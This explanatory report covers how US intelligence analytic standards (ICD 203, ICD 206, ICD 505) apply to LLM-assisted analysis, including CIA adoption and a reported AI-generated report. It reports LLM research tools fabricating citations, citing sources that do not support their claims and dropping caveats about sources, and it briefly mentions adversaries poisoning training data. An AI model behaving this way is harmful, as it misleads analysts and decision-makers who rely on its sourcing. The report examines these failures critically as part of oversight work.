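# Applying US intelligence analytic standards (ICD 203) to AI-assisted and machine-generated analysis

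## What does ICD 203 require of an intelligence assessment?

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the standards that US intelligence analysts must meet when they write an assessment. It covers all 18 organizations in the intelligence community (IC), including the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the IC, issues the directive and oversees compliance. Analysts now do part of their work with large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from text and write answers to prompts. The directive does not mention AI, but its standards apply to every analytic product, including those that analysts write with LLMs.

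Analysts make analytic products from raw material such as an intercepted call, a satellite image or a spy's report. Under ODNI's companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), these products can be graphics, databases or interactive publications as well as written studies. To qualify, a product must be created by an agency's analysts, reviewed or validated by the agency, and sent to readers outside it. The most prominent reader is the President, who receives the President's Daily Brief. Most products are secret, but ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) is public and names policymakers, "warfighters" and domestic law enforcement as its readers.

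### From the Iraq estimate to the current text

In October 2002 the US intelligence community judged, in a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004 that analysts had overstated most of the main judgments or lacked the reporting to support them, and had not told readers how uncertain those judgments were. Much of the case on biological weapons relied on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account.

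In December 2004, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI). According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's website, the act also required the DNI's office (ODNI) to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, free of political considerations, drawn from all available sources and sound in its tradecraft. ICD 203 turns that list into working rules. The first version dates from 21 June 2007. James Clapper, then DNI, signed its replacement, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), on 2 January 2015.

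ODNI has since added two technical amendments. One strengthened the position of the analytic ombuds, the official who hears complaints about biased or distorted analysis. The amendment's signature block is dated 21 January 2022, but that date must be wrong because the text cites a memorandum of 22 August 2022. The other amendment requires agency heads to ensure that analysts receive annual training on the standards. It most likely dates from June 2023, the month the U.S. Intelligence Community gives for the latest revision. Congress had legislated for such training about six months earlier.

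There is no sign of a newer version of ICD 203. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, showed none in July 2026, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the two amendments. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), published in August, is better evidence. It describes one section of the bill as codifying ICD 203 and does not mention a replacement.

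### Five standards, and nine inside the fifth

Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, and based on all available sources of intelligence. The fifth standard is that it must follow nine tradecraft standards, which in plain words are these:

1. Describe how good and how credible the sources, data and methods are.
2. State how uncertain the main judgments are, and why.
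3. Keep information apart from assumptions and judgments.
4. Weigh alternative explanations and outcomes.
5. Be relevant to the reader and address implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically, with the main message first.
7. Say whether the judgment has changed since earlier products, and why.
8. Make the most accurate judgment possible, and do not dodge hard ones for fear of being wrong.
9. Use visual material where it conveys the point better than text.

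Analysts adapt the nine standards to each product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers, so a two-paragraph crisis update need not look like a national estimate. Most of the standards use "should" to describe what a product does. The word "must" appears only in the second, in its rules on how to word probability and confidence.

### Sources

An analyst who relies on a source should tell the reader what might make the source right or wrong: how it got the information, how old the information is, what motive or bias the source may have, and whether an adversary could have planted the information. Describing the source as "a mid-level official with second-hand access, whose earlier reports have mostly proved accurate" gives the reader much more of this than writing "a reliable source reports".

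ICD 206, which ODNI reissued in January 2015, sets the detailed rules for citing sources. It applies to types of product that agencies nominate for a central list, and it has three main parts. The first is the source reference citation, a numbered endnote. Analysts must add one whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific judgment, alternative or confidence level depends on one. The note gives the source's producer, title and date, and an identifier that lets a reader with the right access find it. It should cite the most original source available, so an analyst who has a report should cite it rather than a summary of it.

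A source descriptor is a short account of a source's quality, as in the example above. For intelligence and diplomatic reports, analysts must derive the descriptor from the source document, and they must note and explain any substantial change. For most public material, they may write their own. In a source summary statement, analysts assess the sources as a whole, covering their strengths and gaps, which ones matter most to the key judgments, and where they corroborate or contradict one another. ODNI strongly encourages this statement but does not require it.

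ODNI's directive normally requires agencies to preserve a record of any dynamic or short-lived source, such as a web posting or the transcript of a chat session, for at least a year. When a new type of source does not fit the endnote format, agencies refer it to ODNI, which can issue a supplementary standard, as it did in December 2024 for public, commercial and open-source material.

### Likelihood and confidence

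ICD 203 distinguishes likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how well the evidence and reasoning support the judgment. People often conflate the two in ordinary speech. An analyst who has tossed a coin a thousand times and one who has never seen it may both put the probability of heads at 50%, but the second has almost no grounds for that number. Similarly, the judgment that a coup is unlikely may rest on a well-placed source in the general staff or on two newspaper articles.

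For likelihood, analysts must choose from fixed terms:

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable (improbably) |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable (probably) |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain(ly) | nearly certain |

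ODNI discourages mixing the two sets of terms, and a product that does mix them must carry a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing. The scale runs from 1% to 99%, so it has no term for certainty. Its bands also vary in width. "Likely" spans 25 percentage points, so it covers both an event at 56% and one at 79%, while "almost certain" spans only four. Neighbouring bands share their edges, so 80% is both "likely" and "very likely".

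ICD 203 has no comparable table for confidence. The directive ties confidence to the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic, but it does not define "high", "moderate" or "low". It prohibits putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, which ODNI says is to avoid confusion. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" may think that an attack is nearly certain, when the analyst meant something like 60% on good evidence. A product may still give both measures in consecutive sentences, and good ones do. Analysts should also explain what causes the uncertainty and name indicators, meaning observable events that would raise or lower it.

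### Assumptions, alternatives and objectivity

Under the third tradecraft standard, readers should be able to tell underlying information, assumptions and judgments apart. Underlying information is what the sources report. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports the argument. A judgment is the conclusion the analyst draws from both. "The brigade left its barracks on Tuesday" is information, "the army obeys the president" is an assumption, and "the president is preparing a crackdown" is a judgment. When an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills a large gap in the evidence, the analyst should state the assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong.

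The fourth standard, analysis of alternatives, requires analysts to assess rival hypotheses systematically. In the Iraq case, for example, the CIA believed that the high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were parts for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's specialists thought this unlikely, and the tubes turned out to be for conventional rockets. Under ICD 203, an analyst should set out such a rival explanation with its likelihood, assumptions or implications for the United States, and name the indicators that would favour it. This matters most when the uncertainty is large or an improbable event would have severe effects.

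ODNI words the first of the five standards, objectivity, as a duty of people. Analysts must be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning and use techniques that "reveal and mitigate bias". They must also consider contrary information and watch for the influence of positions their agency already holds. A separate standard, independence from political consideration, addresses pressure from readers or superiors who want a particular answer.

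An invented judgment shows how the rules work together. Here is a bad version:

> Reliable sources indicate with high confidence that Norland will probably mine the Sarn Strait, and there is a real possibility that this will happen soon.

The sentence mixes confidence with likelihood. "Real possibility" is not on the scale, nobody can check "soon", and "reliable sources" could be anyone. A version that complies is longer:

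> Norland's navy is likely to lay mines in the Sarn Strait before the end of March. We have moderate confidence in this judgment. Satellite images of 3 March show crews loading mines at the main naval base, and an intercepted order of 5 March tells two ships to prepare for sea. However, a naval officer describes the loading as an exercise. The officer has only second-hand knowledge of the plans, but the officer's earlier reports have mostly been accurate. We judge that explanation unlikely, though it would become more likely if crews returned the mines to storage. We assume that the navy will not act without the president's approval. If we are wrong, mining could begin with less warning. In January we judged mining unlikely, but we have changed our judgment because of the new images and order.

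A real product would cite the images, the order and the officer's report in endnotes. Following the standards lets the reader see what the forecast is based on and lets a reviewer check in April whether it came true, but it doesn't make the forecast correct.

### Who checks

ICD 203 makes ODNI's Deputy Director for Mission Integration responsible for evaluating products against the tradecraft standards. Each year that office picks subjects or regions to review. It sends agencies the rating criteria, reports its findings to Congress and turns the best products into training material. Every agency must also run its own reviews and report on them annually. The U.S. Intelligence Community describes ODNI's part of this work as evaluations of hundreds of products, a confidential yearly survey of thousands of analysts and managers, and hundreds of interviews with senior readers.

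The analytic ombuds handles complaints, a role that ODNI traces to section 1020 of the 2004 act. The ombuds is a senior executive who holds no other post in ODNI and can counsel analysts, arbitrate, recommend changes and open inquiries into poor tradecraft or politicisation. Analysts at other agencies must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those procedures will not preserve confidentiality.

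Congress tightened these arrangements in December 2025 with the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The act requires training on the standards to be a stand-alone course that teaches analysts how to report bias or politicisation. ODNI's report on the subject, which previously gave only the number and themes of incidents, must now list each product that drew a complaint in the past year. The act also makes the IC-wide survey of objectivity a legal requirement and orders five agencies, including the NSA and the DIA, to run their own surveys for two years.

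ODNI, which does the checking, has shrunk. Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025) put its staff at slightly under 2,000 in January 2025 and around 1,500 that August, with another 200 jobs still to be cut. In June 2026 an acting director removed roughly 50 more people within days (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*). According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the 2025 reorganisation, several functions move into Mission Integration and the National Intelligence Council, which writes national estimates. The fact sheet does not mention the product reviews or the ombuds.

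Mission Integration is still formally responsible for the reviews. ODNI's *Leadership* page listed Trent Maul as head of Mission Integration in November 2026, and Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) reported in October that his powers were growing. The page lists no analytic ombuds, but the post may still be filled. Maul also leads the President's Daily Brief and the National Intelligence Council. This design is awkward whoever holds the jobs, because one official oversees the most prominent products, runs the programme that grades them and supervises the ombuds.

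Complaints and surveys also depend on analysts being willing to speak. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching them to keep quiet. Officials can use the standards themselves against analysts. The fact sheet justifies closing ODNI's long-range forecasting group partly by saying that its draft report violated tradecraft standards. Then-director Tulsi Gabbard's own team made that finding, and the fact sheet does not specify which standards the report violated.

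A bill now in the Senate would prevent the Director of National Intelligence from weakening the rules. Section 603 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the committee reported it in May, would write the five analytic standards and nine tradecraft standards into law and change most uses of "should" to "shall". Products of 300 words or more, except those for the President's Daily Brief, would need a section explaining their tradecraft, and agencies would have to measure how well individual analysts comply. The bill keeps ICD 203's probability terms but leaves out the ban on combining confidence and likelihood in one sentence, which would remain a matter of ODNI policy.

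## What have ODNI and the CIA decided about AI in analysis?

ODNI put its AI rules in a separate directive, ICD 505, rather than rewriting ICD 203. ICD 505 directs agencies to build and deploy AI so that analysts can still meet the existing standards. The CIA has not published comparable rules, but its officials have explained their approach in speeches and interviews. In April 2026, the deputy director announced that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

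### The Chief AI Officer

On 4 April 2024 an ODNI spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk (2024) that John Beieler had become the IC's first Chief AI Officer. He remained ODNI's head of science and technology. A week earlier the White House budget office had told all federal agencies to appoint such an officer within 60 days, but the IC had already started. Beieler led a council of AI chiefs from all 18 IC organizations. The council answered directly to Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence. Federal News Network reported that it had been meeting every two weeks for two months.

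Allison Curran now holds the post and chairs the council, according to ODNI's leadership page at the end of November 2026. She too has other jobs, as deputy director for Policy and Capabilities and as director for science and technology. Her office governs the AI tools analysts use, while Mission Integration, a separate part of ODNI, grades analytic products against ICD 203. The two offices have some formal contact through a Mission Integration official who advises the council.

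### What ICD 505 requires

Haines signed ICD 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. Most of the directive deals with privacy, security, data and risk management, but three sections directly address analysis.

Section D.2 of ICD 505, on governance, prohibits unlawful discriminatory bias in the IC's AI and directs the Chief AI Officer to work with other offices on "unintended bias". Its one sentence on analytic bias refers readers to ICD 203 and its implementing guidance, which avoids creating two competing definitions of objectivity. However, ICD 203 makes objectivity a duty of analysts, and an LLM may favour one explanation because of its training data even if no analyst shares that bias. Elsewhere, ICD 505 partly addresses this problem by requiring agencies to have a process for dealing with inaccurate or unintentionally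 biased outputs.

Under Section D.6, people remain responsible for the analysis and decisions they derive from AI. Staff must understand what each tool is suitable for and be able to challenge, reject or replace its findings "when appropriate". The section also requires agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies can omit the notice for operational or security reasons or to protect sources and methods. That exception could be wide in organizations where most work involves them.

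Section D.7 of ICD 505 requires agencies to keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". When relevant, they must also design and deploy AI so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206. If a tool condensed forty cables into a page with no way to find which cable supports which sentence, an analyst could not write proper endnotes from that page, so the agency should ask for a tool that links each sentence to its cable. But ICD 505 does not require the page itself to meet ICD 203 and sets no test for whether a tool is good enough, so the analyst has to do whatever further work is needed to meet the standard.

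The same section also includes a rule for classifying a model's output. If a model might reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output takes the highest classification and the strictest handling rules of all that data, unless existing guidance supports something else. A summary of newspaper articles could therefore be classified top secret because of data the model had processed earlier, which would make it hard for the analyst to share.

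Agencies must also record each model in a central registry, audit their AI periodically and keep testing it for changes in performance. These records could help a reviewer work out why a tool misled an analyst, if the reviewer knows which tool the analyst used. ODNI's separate December 2024 sourcing standard covers the citation of AI tools.

### Free chatbots and "substantially influenced"

ICD 505 exempts an AI tool from nearly all of these duties if the tool is available to the public free of charge, no agency has modified it, and IC staff use it on the same terms as everyone else and in line with law and policy. The exemption can cover a free public chatbot but not a paid subscription to a better version of it.

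An analyst who asks the free version to summarise foreign newspapers would therefore have no duty under ICD 505 to tell readers that AI had shaped the result, and the traceability rule would not apply either. ODNI does not explain the exemption in the directive, though an agency would find it hard to audit or register a model it does not own or control. ICD 203 and ICD 206 would still apply to any resulting analytic product.

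For tools that are not exempt, the duty to notify depends on the words "substantially influenced", which ODNI leaves undefined. Consider some ordinary cases:

- An AI system translates the intercept on which the main judgment depends.
- It ranks ten thousand documents, and the analyst reads the top fifty.
- It suggests an alternative explanation, which the analyst investigates and adopts.
- It drafts the key judgment, and the analyst rewrites every sentence.

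Any of these could change the conclusion, and in the second case the analyst may never know what the ranking left out. If agencies read the phrase broadly, almost every product will soon carry the notice and readers will start to ignore it. Under a narrow reading, readers will rarely learn that AI was involved. The clause also refers to "IC data" without specifying whether that includes finished assessments. The Chief AI Officer has the authority to issue standards that would settle both points, but there is still no public definition.

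### Is the directive still in force?

ICD 505 is probably still in force. After President Trump took office, ODNI made technical amendments to it to reflect his orders of 20 January 2025 ending federal diversity programmes, and the amended version contains all the clauses on analysis described above. Curran still holds the post that ICD 505 provides for and chairs its council. No replacement directive is public.

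ICD 505 sets out to advance National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued on 24 October 2024, and its companion framework on AI risk. Trump signed the successor to NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memorandum as rescinding and replacing NSM-25, and as shifting the priority from governance to adoption. NSPM-11 also gives the Director of National Intelligence tasks with deadlines, so further rules for the IC may follow.

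The new policy retains human responsibility. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) lists the policy's four themes as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. A White House fact sheet also calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and for clear lines of accountability.

The President's rescission of NSM-25 need not affect ICD 505's passages on analytic bias, accountability, notice and traceability, which do not rely on that memorandum. But the directive's risk-management rules require ODNI to adopt, at a minimum, the use restrictions and safeguards in NSM-25 and its companion framework. Those rules are also the only part of ICD 505 that applies to free public chatbots. ODNI has not publicly explained what takes the memorandum's place.

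### The CIA from 2023 to 2025

The IC had tried machine-written reports before LLMs became popular. About six years before the CIA's first public chatbot project, ODNI ran an open competition for software that could imitate an analyst's report. The winning entry, by a French programmer, looked good but did not make much sense, according to Breaking Defense. ODNI still called the results "highly encouraging".

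Osiris, the CIA's first publicly known LLM tool, is a chatbot that works on open-source material (public or commercially available information). Its existence became public in 2023. By May 2024 thousands of analysts across the IC were using it, according to an Associated Press interview with Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer (Bajak, 2024, *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*). It was the only LLM in wide use at the CIA that the agency had disclosed.

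Linda Weissgold, who had recently retired as head of CIA analysis, saw uses for AI in finding overlooked reports, alerting analysts overnight and plotting events on maps. But Weissgold, who had once briefed President George W. Bush, told an Intelligence and National Security Alliance webinar that she could not imagine answering a president's "why" by pointing to a black box, Breaking Defense reported.

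Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's AI chief, expressed a similar view in a 2024 interview with Federal News Network. She said LLMs were helping officers group, search and summarise open-source reporting, and that the CIA wanted to augment its analysts, not replace them. She stressed training everyone from the general workforce to senior leaders, so that officers would adapt their tradecraft to the new tools and notice when output quality changed. She warned that adversaries could poison a model by planting false material in its training data, and that a model's performance could drift as the data around it changed. The agency was therefore monitoring both its models' outputs and the connections to the models.

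Mulchandani gave the clearest account of how this fitted the existing rules. He told Bajak that generative AI was like a "crazy, drunk friend", who may jolt you into a new idea but whom you would not ask to design an aeroplane. The CIA used it mainly to summarise. Analysts then had to examine the specifics and be able to explain the data they cited and how they reached their conclusions. "Our tradecraft has not changed," he said. On this view, an AI summary helps an analyst find evidence but is not itself the evidence, which agrees with ICD 206's preference for the most original source. He also ruled out having machines replicate the human work of assessing a report's significance or the person who supplied it.

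Within a year, analysts were using the tools more directly in their analysis. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Raman, in a talk at Vanderbilt University on 11 April 2025, disclosed that the CIA had generative AI running on its top secret systems. Analysts were using it to search, summarise and generate "counter-assumptions to their arguments", which is part of the analysis of alternatives. Raman expected AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, to become heavily involved in intelligence work.

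She said the CIA understood "when it's important to have a human in the loop", which implies that sometimes it is not. Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025) quotes her as wanting AI to align with the agency's mission, the law and "our intelligence community standards". Neither account records her naming ICD 203 or explaining how the CIA checked a tool against it.

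### The first AI-generated report

Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* covers remarks by Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, at an event in Washington on 9 April 2026. It reports that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and that it had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The agency would build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms over the next couple of years, according to the article. Ellis said that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents and the agency would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

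The coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts", Ellis said, but would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. It is hard to see how both can be true, because choosing between "likely" and "very likely" in a key judgment is much of the thinking. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft may still do that thinking, but with an answer already proposed. Software is better suited to comparing drafts with the standards. A program can easily catch a sentence that combines a confidence level with a degree of likelihood, though it would need much more knowledge to tell whether the analyst had missed the best alternative explanation.

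The CIA has not disclosed the report's subject, which model wrote it, or who reviewed or received it. No ICD 203 score for the report is public, and it is not publicly known whether anyone tried to score it. If the report went to readers outside the agency, ICD 505 would normally have required a notice that AI had produced it, but the CIA has not said whether the report carried one.

Press accounts disagree about how much people contributed to the report. Defense One says the CIA used AI "to generate" it, which leaves room for a human editor. Politico's story, which Simple News Channel reposted as *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), calls it the agency's first "autonomous intelligence report". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* cites Politico but calls the report "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written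 without humans* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that no humans were involved in writing it. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the technology and national security nonprofit that hosted the event, calls the report only "AI-assisted" in its *AI+Intelligence Summit*.

Some of these accounts are more reliable than others. The Decoder's wording is second-hand, and Politico does not directly quote Ellis as saying "autonomous". Defense One does, but he was describing a role AI would play within a decade. SCSP heard the speech at its own event, but the wording of its newsletter summary may be imprecise. The evidence shows only that AI generated the text, and the human role is unknown. Ellis's assurance that humans would make the key decisions was about the CIA's future use of AI, so it does not establish what role they had in this report.

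The report may not have been an analytic product. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA’s AI Frontier* (2026), a commentator's account of the speech, describes the report as a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, which recruits and runs spies. The directorate's reports normally pass on what a source has said without assessing what it means. No other account confirms the directorate's involvement. If this account is correct, ICD 203 would not apply directly to the report, and the AI may have put an officer's notes into a standard format, which is useful but much less dramatic than writing an assessment.

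The lack of detail is striking because the CIA had recently publicised its quality control. In February 2026 its director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 products that, according to the CIA (2026), fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political consideration. A presidential advisory board had selected them from hundreds of reports written over the past decade, and Ellis led the internal review that reached the same conclusion. He announced the AI-generated report less than two months later. The CIA could presumably also disclose whether that report met the standards, even if its subject has to stay secret.

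### Since the announcement

In prepared remarks on 30 June 2026, Ratcliffe said the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct" because no approach is risk-free (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). The agency had completed nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months and aimed to finish most new ones within six months each. Previously, a large purchase and its security assessment had often taken three years or more.

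Correcting course is a reasonable way to adopt a technology that changes every few months, but it depends on noticing mistakes. A translation tool that fails will often produce visible nonsense, whereas a flawed key judgment may read well and may not be recognized as wrong until events contradict it. Ratcliffe did not explain how the CIA would detect such errors, and his speech does not mention analytic standards. He did say that good intelligence requires good judgment and that "only people can decide which path to follow".

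Agencies may also keep changing models. Ellis said in April that the CIA would spread its work across several vendors so that no single company could constrain it, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with administration policy. An agency has to retest its tools after each change, because a prompt that yields careful, well-sourced summaries from one model may not do so from another.

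Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, reported in September that the NSA and the DIA, like the CIA, were reorganising to adopt AI faster. At the April summit, the DIA's AI chief, Major General Robert Kinney, boasted of completing a purchasing process in 40 days, and SCSP described technical experts working alongside military commands to deploy tools such as ChatDIA in as little as three months. The CIA's journal has published a counterintelligence analyst's views on delegating analysis to AI (Martin, in *AI and expertise*), but these are not agency policy.

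## Can AI-assisted analysis meet the rules on sources and uncertainty?

LLMs easily produce endnotes and probability terms in the format the directives require. Making sure that the endnotes support the text and that "likely" events happen 55–80% of the time is harder. In tests from 2025 and 2026, leading models' citations failed to support the claim 6% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, the scoring and how much the model searched. Almost none of these tests used intelligence material, so applying their results to an agency's tools is extrapolation.

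### How an LLM attaches a citation

Many AI research tools retrieve documents before they answer. The software splits a collection into passages, finds those that best match the question and puts them into the LLM's prompt, each with a label. The LLM includes these labels in its answer, and the software turns each one into a link or an endnote. The LLM generates the labels the same way as the rest of the text, so a sentence may not follow from the passage it cites.

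Sometimes the cited source does not exist. *ReportBench* (2025), a test of AI agents that write academic surveys, describes a model that made up the web address it cited for a claim about counting bus passengers from video. In another case, OpenAI's Deep Research agent described a real researcher's work but credited it to a different paper. A reader who followed that citation would find a real document that did not support the claim.

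Checking every endnote can miss other failures. In the invented Norland assessment, a naval officer with only second-hand knowledge describes the loading of mines as an exercise. If an LLM shortens this to "a naval officer describes the loading as an exercise", the citation is correct but the reader is no longer told that the officer's knowledge is second-hand. Similarly, if two agencies each summarise the same intercepted order, an LLM that retrieves the order and both summaries may write that three reports point to mining. All three citations would be accurate, but there would be only one piece of evidence.

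### How often citations fail

In some fields, AI now invents sources less often than it cites real ones that don't support its claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations from AI agents working on unsolved biomedical questions. Only about 35 (0.7%) pointed to records that did not exist, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. Another LLM judged this from titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support deeper in a paper. At a rate of 15.9%, a product with forty endnotes would have about six that cite a real document that doesn't support the claim. Software can catch an invented source by looking up its serial number, but a person or another model has to read the document to catch an unsupported claim.

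In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 LLMs write cited reports on research questions from a set of 130. Their software fetched each cited page, and a second LLM judged whether the page supported the claim. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the cited pages supported only 39–77% of claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 77%, while the newer Opus 4.6 scored only 54%, so an agency that upgrades its model cannot assume the citations will improve.

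More searching made the results worse. Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two models could make, and measured the share of claims that the cited page supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

This is awkward for intelligence work because ICD 203 requires analysis to draw on all available sources. Analysts may get better results by asking a tool several narrow questions instead of one broad one, but the experiment did not test that.

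The scoring may overstate the problem. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and it counts a claim as unsupported when the judge is uncertain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other tests with different figures. In one, accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues also left out tools that search an organisation's internal documents, which an agency would need for classified reporting. Their test would probably miss both the lost caveat and the double-counted order, because each cited document supports its sentence.

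*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) is closer to intelligence work. In its final stage, models draft threat reports from articles about cyberattacks, extracting technical traces of the attack and matching the attacker's behaviour to a standard catalogue. A survey of the field, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), describes a test with the same stages of triage, deep search and drafting. In that test, no model wrote reports that analysts would accept on complex questions such as who was behind an attack. According to the survey, most studies also don't clearly distinguish drafting a report from producing verified intelligence.

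### What ICS 206-01 requires

ODNI's rules for citing AI are in Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 (ICS 206-01), the December 2024 supplement to ICD 206 on public, commercial and open-source material. Federal News Network reported that the standard replaced a 2017 document that was not public. That document did not mention AI, according to a guide by Pangea Research.

Each source needs a descriptor. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's blog post for the software vendor Babel Street, reproduces two of the standard's examples. One describes a think tank's platform and warns that its guest authors often write from the host's policy position. The other, for generative AI, names the platform and gives the prompt, which asked for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. The first helps a reader decide how far to trust the source, while the second records how the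 analyst obtained the text but gives no reason to believe or doubt it.

The standard apparently requires more than that example shows. Zubic's blog post *ICS 206–01* lists the tool's name, model version and relevant parameters, the origin of its training data, and performance measures such as precision and recall. Precision is the share of a tool's hits that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct items that it finds. Both measures make sense for software that looks for tanks in satellite images, but they are much harder to apply to a chatbot's essay on Beijing because there is no agreed list of items to find.

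Pangea Research thinks a fuller descriptor could convey a model's credibility much as one does for a human source, with training data treated as the model's access, its accuracy rate as its reliability, and its known failures and biases as its limitations. This comparison is useful for image recognition but weaker for LLMs. The Norland officer has some access to the navy and a record of mostly accurate reports. An LLM that summarises one of those reports adds no access of its own and may garble the report. The endnote should therefore cite the officer's report, as ICD 206's preference for original sources implies, and the product can describe the LLM as part of the method.

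If an LLM answers from its training alone, the analyst may have no report to cite. The analyst cannot tell whether a statement about Norland's navy came from an official document, a rumour or a mixture of texts, so the statement can be a lead but should not support a judgment. An overall accuracy rate does not solve this problem, because it may have been measured on quite different material. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, advises analysts to ask whether the data used to develop a tool resemble their own data, and what the tool's outputs represent.

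Two other rules in ICS 206-01 may help more than the descriptor. When a provider is not the original source, the citation should identify who created or owns the data, where it is hosted and any changes made to it. An analyst who follows this rule should notice when three articles repeat one news agency story. The standard also keeps ICD 206's one-year preservation rule for rapidly changing sources. An LLM's answer should qualify, since the same prompt may produce a different answer tomorrow, so the analyst needs to save both the prompt and the answer.

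The standard applies to public, commercial and open-source material, so it does not clearly cover an LLM's summary of secret cables, although the disclosure and traceability rules in ICD 206 and ICD 505 still apply. Jason Barrett, the IC's open-source executive, told GovCIO Media & Research that the standard was "the first of several updates". ODNI's list of directives shows no other standard under ICD 206 and notes that IC policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

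### Separating information, assumption and judgment

The third tradecraft standard requires the text to distinguish what a source reported from what the tool inferred, even when the citations are correct. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) sets out what an AI tool would have to do to meet that standard. McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst, wrote it during a fellowship at Harvard.

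For underlying information, the tool must cite original documents so that an analyst can recreate the finding, and mark what it has taken word for word. It must also be able to report facts without characterising them. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. A summary that says only that the suspect drove "evasively" replaces these facts with an interpretation.

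The tool may still offer that interpretation, but must label it as an interpretation and cite a source for the premise, such as a document that defines counter-surveillance. Its assumptions must be consistent, and it must revise them when new information arrives. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should change its findings about the suspect. When it makes a judgment, it must follow the format in the prompt, distinguish among information, assumptions and conclusions, and reach a plausible conclusion that fits the evidence.

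Some of these criteria are easy to test. Software can check whether a quotation matches the document, and a tester can add the report about the other driver and see what changes. Judging plausibility takes an experienced reader, and two such readers may disagree. Avoiding characterisation is also difficult, because the choice of facts can suggest a conclusion. A summary that lists the red lights but omits that the driver was rushing someone to hospital is misleading, even though it contains only facts. McMahon proposes the criteria as a basis for experiments and reports no results.

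McMahon also reads the word "methodologies" in ICD 203's first tradecraft standard, which covers sources and data as well, as broad enough to include a note on what an AI tool contributed. The reading is reasonable, and it would let analysts disclose AI use without waiting for the amendment that McMahon also proposes. But as McMahon points out, analysts may not know that AI sorted or processed material before it reached them.

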